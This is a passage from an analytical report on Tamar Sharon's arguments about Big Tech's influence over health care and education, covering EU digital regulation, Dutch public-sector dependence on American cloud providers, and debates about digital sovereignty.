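Sharon has also had a more official route to the Commission through the EGE. Since 1991, the group has advised on policies and laws where science and technology raise ethical, social or fundamental rights questions, though the Commission is free to ignore its advice. The members appointed in 2022 were to serve for three years, according to EU Reporter's *New members of the European Group on Ethics in Science*. The group had earlier worked on subjects including AI, the future of work and surveillance.

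*Democracy in the Digital Age* (2023), on how digital technology affects democratic life, is the EGE opinion from Sharon's term that is closest to her subject. The EGE adopts its opinions collectively, so it is evidence of the group's view rather than of Sharon's influence. Her membership shows that the Commission wanted her advice, but not that it took any.

### Rules that might already do the job

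The DSA is the best counterexample to the claim that EU law addresses only harms to individuals. It requires the largest platforms to consider their effects on elections, public debate and public health. *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy* lists two harms to society, disinformation and damage to political processes, among those the law is meant to reduce. But platforms have to assess only the risks from their own services, so the duty does not cover software inside a hospital.

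Even where the duty applies, it may not work well. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law who shared a panel with Sharon in Amsterdam in November 2022, pointed out that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own risks. Outside researchers could assess the risks instead, and the DSA promises them access to data. The University of Amsterdam reported that Helberger asked whether researchers needed only "air and data". She also wanted protection for their independence and choice of research topics, a concern similar to Sharon's about companies in medical research.

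Laws for particular sectors are a more serious challenge to Sharon's argument, since they start from the sector, as she says the law should. *Mapping the regulatory landscape* found that laws other than the AI Act already form a baseline for AI in European health care. The most ambitious recent law is the European Health Data Space Regulation, which took effect in March 2025 and will mostly apply from 2029. It requires makers of electronic patient record systems to support a common exchange format, which should make it easier for hospitals to switch suppliers. It also sets up public bodies to decide who may reuse health data and for what purposes, and forbids uses such as advertising.

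The regulation does less to ensure fair returns. Companies can apply for data to develop products and pay fees based on the cost of providing it, but hospitals get no share of later profits. In 2023, Sharon and a large group of other scholars warned that the draft could erode the public value of sharing health data. The regulation is mainly about data and records, so it would probably not affect the referral program.

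A hospital could avoid much of the trouble by buying more carefully. EU procurement rules let public buyers demand open formats, staff training and help with leaving when a contract ends. Software supplied free of charge can fall outside these rules, because they generally apply to contracts in which the buyer gives something in return. But in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a public body that receives software without paying may still have entered a public contract if it owes something else. In that case, it owed later improvements to the software. If the hospital had promised its nurses' suggestions in exchange for the program, it might have had to hold a tender.

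The strongest objection to the idea that Europe needs a new framework is probably that hospitals can already set conditions on suppliers. Sharon's best answer is that they often don't, because a free program is tempting and no single hospital has much leverage over Google. That would justify a duty to set such conditions, which is much narrower than the overarching framework she asked for.

More regulation also has drawbacks. Bauer, Pandya and Sharma, in *EU Export of Regulatory Overreach*, argue that the DMA is broad and rigid, and that it risks deterring investment and slowing technical development. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Continent of Contradictions* (2026) argues that EU digital laws try to protect small rivals, business users and consumers all at once, and often help one group at the expense of another. This applies more directly to Sharon, because a law that also protected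 spheres would add to these conflicts. For example, consumers might like a free health app that doctors consider bad for medicine.

Conditions on public contracts would avoid some of this because they would not apply to the consumer market. But public bodies would bear more of the burden. A small hospital without a software lawyer might turn down a useful program because it could not complete the paperwork, and its patients would be worse off.

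### The laws in late 2026

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several of these laws. Three of the changes bear on Sharon's case:

- Data would no longer count as personal for a company that has no reasonable way to identify the people concerned, even if somebody else could identify them.
- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would start later. For the uses that the Act lists, such as school admissions, the date would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it would move from August 2027 to as late as August 2028.
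- Some older contracts for custom-made cloud services would escape most of the Data Act's rules on switching. That act, which has applied since September 2025, obliges cloud providers to let customers leave and take their data with them.

The amendment on switching helps Sharon's argument most, because the Data Act is the EU's most direct answer to the risk of dependence, and hospitals with custom-made systems are among the customers who find it hardest to leave. The delay to the AI Act would postpone the only law that does much about the referral program. The narrower definition of personal data only partly helps her argument. It would put more of the companies' work outside the GDPR, where she says much of it already is, but it would also make privacy a more urgent problem than she has tended to consider it.

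Some supporters of simplifying EU technology rules are not allies of Big Tech. Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, said in its *What’s Behind Europe’s Push to “Simplify” Tech Regulation?* that 27 national sets of rules make it harder for European technology companies to grow. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* calls for more precise rules rather than fewer. But the large companies have also lobbied hard for weaker laws. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than 35 million euros on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch organization that investigates multinationals.

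Enforcement has been uneven. *Optimizing for happiness* describes companies that refuse or delay complying with the DSA and DMA and continue to operate in the EU while the Commission investigates or fines them. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million under the DMA. In December it fined Elon Musk's platform X 120 million euros, partly for failing to give researchers access to data. This was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA, and IViR noted that Musk was soon calling for the EU to be abolished.

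In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the DMA. This could count against Sharon and Gellert's argument, because public services run on these clouds and gatekeeper rules could reduce that dependence through ordinary market law. The EU's separate Tech Sovereignty Package also addresses dependence. But neither would give doctors a say in how a program defines urgency. Of the three risks, European law still does the least about the reshaping of a sector.

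## Public-sector dependence and digital sovereignty

Dutch politicians now discuss dependence on technology companies more than any other risk Sharon describes. They took up the issue largely because Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and most of them understand dependence more narrowly than she does.

### Google Classroom

Sharon's clearest example of how a public service becomes dependent is Google Classroom, software that teachers use to set assignments and collect pupils' work. Many schools adopted it when the pandemic closed their buildings. In her 2022 interview with Riemens, Sharon accepted that it might have been useful during lockdown, but she said "we have become too dependent" and that Google is hard to get out of the classroom once it is established there.

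A school that closes on Friday, for example, needs a way to teach on Monday, and Google's basic version is free and ready to use. Over the next two years, teachers build their lessons in it, parents learn to look there for homework, and the school stops maintaining whatever it used before. When the emergency ends, the school stays with Google by default, because leaving would take a decision, a budget, a summer of moving files and a staff willing to learn another system.

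A Radboud University spokesperson told the campus magazine Vox, in *Is Radboud University too dependent on Big Tech?*, that the university's dependence on Microsoft grows with each function it adopts, as does the cost of limiting that dependence. Bart Jacobs, who co-founded iHub with Sharon, gave the example of Microsoft's login increasingly replacing SURFconext, the login system that Dutch universities share.

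Schools can still win concessions from large technology companies by bargaining together. In 2021, after an assessment found serious privacy risks in Google's school software, two organizations that negotiate for Dutch schools and universities got the company to change how it handled pupils' data. But the deal also removed the best legal reason for schools to leave Google, which is roughly what Sharon would have predicted.

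### The Sphere Transgression Watch

At the 2022 PublicSpaces conference, Sharon presented the Sphere Transgression Watch, a website her team had launched that April. The site records the activities of Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, Palantir, IBM, Meta, Alphabet and 23andMe, according to Radboud University's *New digital tool reveals spheres of influence of big tech companies*. It covers sectors including health, education, politics, culture, news and urban planning. Visitors can view one sector or follow one company across all of them, and a timeline shows how its presence has changed. Anyone can propose an entry through a form on the site or by email, and the team then adds it.

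The site shows breadth well. Readers who know Microsoft for office software can see how many health projects it has joined, and when. But the site can't show whether any of these projects did harm or how much control Microsoft gained. A three-month pilot and a records system that a hospital can't work without each count as one initiative. To measure dependence, the team would need to know how many hospitals use a product, for which tasks, and what it would cost them to stop.

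A rising line on the timeline also needs careful reading, because the team mainly studies health and relies on outsiders for much of the rest. Health may look busier than farming partly because more of the contributors were watching it. The list has eight American companies and one Chinese company, so the site cannot be used to check whether European suppliers behave differently.

Sharon called the site a living tool, but probably no one still updates it regularly. The European grant behind it ran from 2019 to 2023, according to iHub, and Radboud University's *Digital Good* describes the parent project in the past tense, though the site still asks for contributions. If new entries have stopped, the site is still useful as a history of the years before generative AI reached most offices and classrooms, but not as a guide to the present.

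### *The Digital Dilemma* and later appearances

Sharon reached a wider audience with a short documentary about her work, directed by Stephane Kaas. The 18-minute film covers subjects from homework and grocery shopping to health care and farm life, according to Ammodo's *The Digital Dilemma* (2025). The film is about whether digitalization benefits the public or mainly enriches Silicon Valley. In it, Sharon argues for regulation and "a shift in thinking" so that technology serves the public interest again. iHub's announcement of the film, *The Digital Dilemma* (2025), lists privacy, autonomy and public accountability among the principles under threat, so privacy was still part of her case.

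She developed the point about thinking in a public interview at a Nijmegen festival in March 2026. According to the program in Radboud Reflects' *The Digital Age* (2026), she argued that digitization has become the framework in which people think about problems in schools, hospitals and even courts. The program listed creativity, empathy and the right to a fair trial among the values that need room. She is angrier in her endorsement of the book *Governing the Digital Society*, where she complains of the influence of "tech tycoons" on politics and describes the current tide of digitalization as "a non-democratic and profit-seeking force".

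Most of this would apply to a technology company from any country. In its description of her DigiPub project, iHub says that current approaches to digital sovereignty are "still too limited", partly because it is unclear what sovereignty should mean in each public sector. That seems right. For a tax office, it might mean being able to collect taxes during a diplomatic crisis, while for a school it might mean that teachers decide how pupils learn to read. Sharon appears to have said much less in public about government cloud contracts than about hospitals and schools. At Radboud, Jacobs and the privacy researcher Jaap-Henk Hoepman have been more prominent on cloud contracts.

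### The Dutch debate

In January 2026 the Dutch broadcaster NOS published an analysis of 16,500 domain names belonging to government bodies, hospitals, schools and other essential organizations. It found that 67 percent had a link to at least one American cloud service, and 49 percent to Microsoft, according to Dutch News' *Dutch public and private sectors dependent on US cloud services*. Like the Sphere Transgression Watch, these figures don't measure the degree of dependence, so a school that only holds meetings on Microsoft Teams counts as much as a ministry that keeps all its files with Microsoft. The hospital figures are more informative. About 70 hospitals had online patient portals, 29 of which relied on American servers, 28 of them on Microsoft's.

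Dutch politicians have two main fears about depending on American cloud companies. One is that American law lets intelligence and law enforcement agencies demand data from these companies even when the data are stored in Europe. The other is that the US government could use sanctions to make a company cut off a customer. According to Vox's *Call to Executive Board*, this happened in 2022 to Amsterdam Trade Bank, which had Russian ties. Microsoft blocked the bank's access to its own email and customer records, the bank went bankrupt, and at first even the receiver could not get access.

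The case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague is harder to dismiss as unusual than that of a Russian-linked bank. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court.

The Rathenau Institute comes closer to Sharon's concerns. Its July 2025 study, *Koers zetten richting digitale autonomie* ("Setting a course for digital autonomy"), argues that the problem extends well beyond government clouds to teachers and family doctors. The English summary, *From digital dependence to digital autonomy* (March 2026), describes the harm as public organizations gradually losing control of their core processes, and does not treat reducing dependence as a goal in itself. The institute wants public bodies to keep their own IT staff, work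 out the cost of switching in advance, and show that their exit plans work. It would apply the same purchasing rules to free services, which would cover a case like Google Classroom.

In an open letter published on March 10, 2025, Hoepman asked Radboud's Executive Board to make independence from Big Tech within three years an explicit goal of the university. The letter had 632 signatories. Their names were removed from the page that June, so it no longer shows whether Sharon signed.

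Much of the *Open letter to the Executive Board* is about the risk that Trump orders Microsoft to switch off the university's email or hand over its data. The letter also objects that digital services shape how people teach and do research, an objection that would apply even if Microsoft were a Dutch company. Its example is Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft was pushing in Word before the university had decided what part generative AI should play in its teaching.

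The board replied within weeks that digital sovereignty would be a key theme of its new strategy, though it also called products such as Microsoft 365 "highly secure" (Vox's *Executive Board* (2025)). It announced few concrete steps, which disappointed Hoepman. The following year, Radboud University started a Digital Sovereignty Programme with two managers and began work on a "digital emergency kit" to keep essential processes running in a crisis. The kit is a sensible response to the fear of a sudden cutoff, but it has no bearing on Copilot.

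### A hospital that leaves Microsoft

If a Dutch hospital moved its email, documents and patient portal from Microsoft's cloud to a Utrecht firm that owns its servers, that would address the complaint that the supplier is foreign, but not the complaint that a technology supplier shapes the service at all.

The move largely resolves the first complaint, because an American president can no longer order the supplier to cut the hospital off and a Dutch judge can enforce the contract. This holds only while the supplier stays Dutch and does not rent computing power from Amazon. When NOS published its figures, an American company was about to take over Solvinity, a Dutch firm that helps run DigiD, the system residents use to log in to government services. Officials said they could stop the sale only if it threatened national security.

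The new portal may do nothing about the second complaint. If it makes patients choose their symptoms from a menu, as Microsoft's did, and shows managers how many messages each doctor answers per hour, doctors will still answer quickly and briefly, and patients whose symptoms aren't listed will still pick the closest option. The Utrecht firm might even have more influence than Microsoft had, because a company that specializes in hospitals makes more decisions about medical work than one that sells general office software.

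Dutch hospitals already have some experience of this. Most of them get their patient record system from ChipSoft, a Dutch company, and have long complained that it is hard to switch or to connect other suppliers' software. In a similar case from education, Niels Kerssens and José van Dijck studied Bingel, a Finnish-owned learning app used in Dutch primary schools, in the special issue that Stevens and colleagues introduced. They found that the app helped draw a local and national public sector into an international data market.

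Sharon's theory mainly supports the second complaint, since a company of any nationality can convert digital expertise into power over medicine. Nationality still matters to her a little, because one of her two objections to the companies is that they do not answer to the public, and the Dutch parliament can regulate a firm in Utrecht more easily than one near Seattle. But a private Dutch firm does not answer to patients as a public body should, so the move only reduces that problem.

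Lotje Siffels, who worked with Sharon on the Dutch contact-tracing app, has made the second complaint most directly. In an October 2026 lecture announced in Utrecht University's *How the presence of Big Tech reshapes values in healthcare*, she argued that the health sector adopts Big Tech's logic and values along with its products, and that if the Dutch only replace those products with their own, they will still accept the values that disrupted care. Like Stevens and colleagues, she wants more attention given to the people in medicine who bring the companies in.

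France's contact-tracing app supports Sharon's argument. The government built it with French partners but still assumed from the start that the pandemic called for an app. The app sent 14 warnings in its first three weeks.

Siffels's list of values is less convincing. She names innovation, efficiency and privacy as the values that have gained ground in health care, but doctors kept patients' information confidential long before there were computers. She may mean privacy in the narrower sense of compliance with data protection rules, which would make more sense. She also seems to underrate what ownership makes possible. If someone at a hospital notices that the symptom menu is a problem, the hospital can delete it if it controls its own software, but can only ask Microsoft to do so if it is a customer.

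### The case for switching and the obstacles

Supporters of European suppliers think the Dutch are too pessimistic. Bits of Freedom's *We are not at the mercy of Big Tech* (2025) accepts that the dependence is real but calls the fatalism unjustified in a country full of digital talent. Hoepman pointed out that Radboud's science faculty already runs its own mail server without trouble. He also argued that each institution that leaves makes it easier for the next to leave and weakens Washington's leverage. Jacobs suggested starting with a few departments and offered iHub as one of them.

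Radboud's spokesperson gave the main objection in 2025, that no European product matched Microsoft 365 for convenience and range. This objection is partly circular, since European products will stay behind as long as nobody buys them, but a single university can't wait for them to improve. If it switches, it has to train everyone on the new system and pay for both systems during the changeover. A lack of skills is another obstacle. The member of parliament Jesse Six Dijkstra told Vox that students too often learn to manage Microsoft 365 instead of setting up a cloud themselves, and he feared that within a few years nobody in the country would know how to set one up.

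Even the critics depend on these products. In an interview with the university magazine Univers, Corien Prins, who chairs the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an advisory body, called for a digital independence day and asked universities what they were willing to sacrifice. She gave the interview over Microsoft Teams, which she agreed was ironic.

Some institutions have now set target dates for becoming independent of the big American companies. The University of Groningen's is 2030, according to its *Afscheid van Big Tech* (2026) ("Farewell to Big Tech"). This is ambitious, because Groningen has relied heavily on Google, as Institutions for Open Societies' *Towards a collective digital autonomy for Dutch universities* notes. France has decided to move millions of government computers off Windows (DW's *Can Europe finally ditch US Tech?* (2026)).

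The Dutch government has been less consistent. It announced in October 2025 that the tax office would move its email to Microsoft. The interior ministry then gave responsibility for digital autonomy to NLdigital, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Google and IBM, and left Dutch cloud providers out of the first step. The constitutional lawyer Reijer Passchier objected sharply, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Don't leave digital autonomy to Big Tech* (2026). The ministry's decision is a good example of the "pull" that Siffels describes, since the ministry itself invited the companies in.

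The European Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package, presented in early June 2026, is meant to increase the supply of alternatives. It promotes investment in AI, chips, cloud infrastructure and open-source software, and one of its goals is to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Project Syndicate's *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty* supports the aim but expresses doubt that the package will achieve it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold 70 percent of Europe's cloud market, so much of the money from new data centers would flow back to them, and they can buy any European start-up that begins to threaten them.

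Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, make a similar criticism of wider European policy. Their examples include DeepL, a German translation company that has partnered with Amazon's cloud business. They also describe a hope in Brussels that European AI companies, including those in health care, can copy Silicon Valley's cycle of start-ups, sales and reinvestment. Success would be good news for anyone mainly worried about Trump, but Sharon and Siffels would have less reason to welcome it, because hospitals would face more companies that need to sell them software quickly, some with the Dutch government's encouragement.
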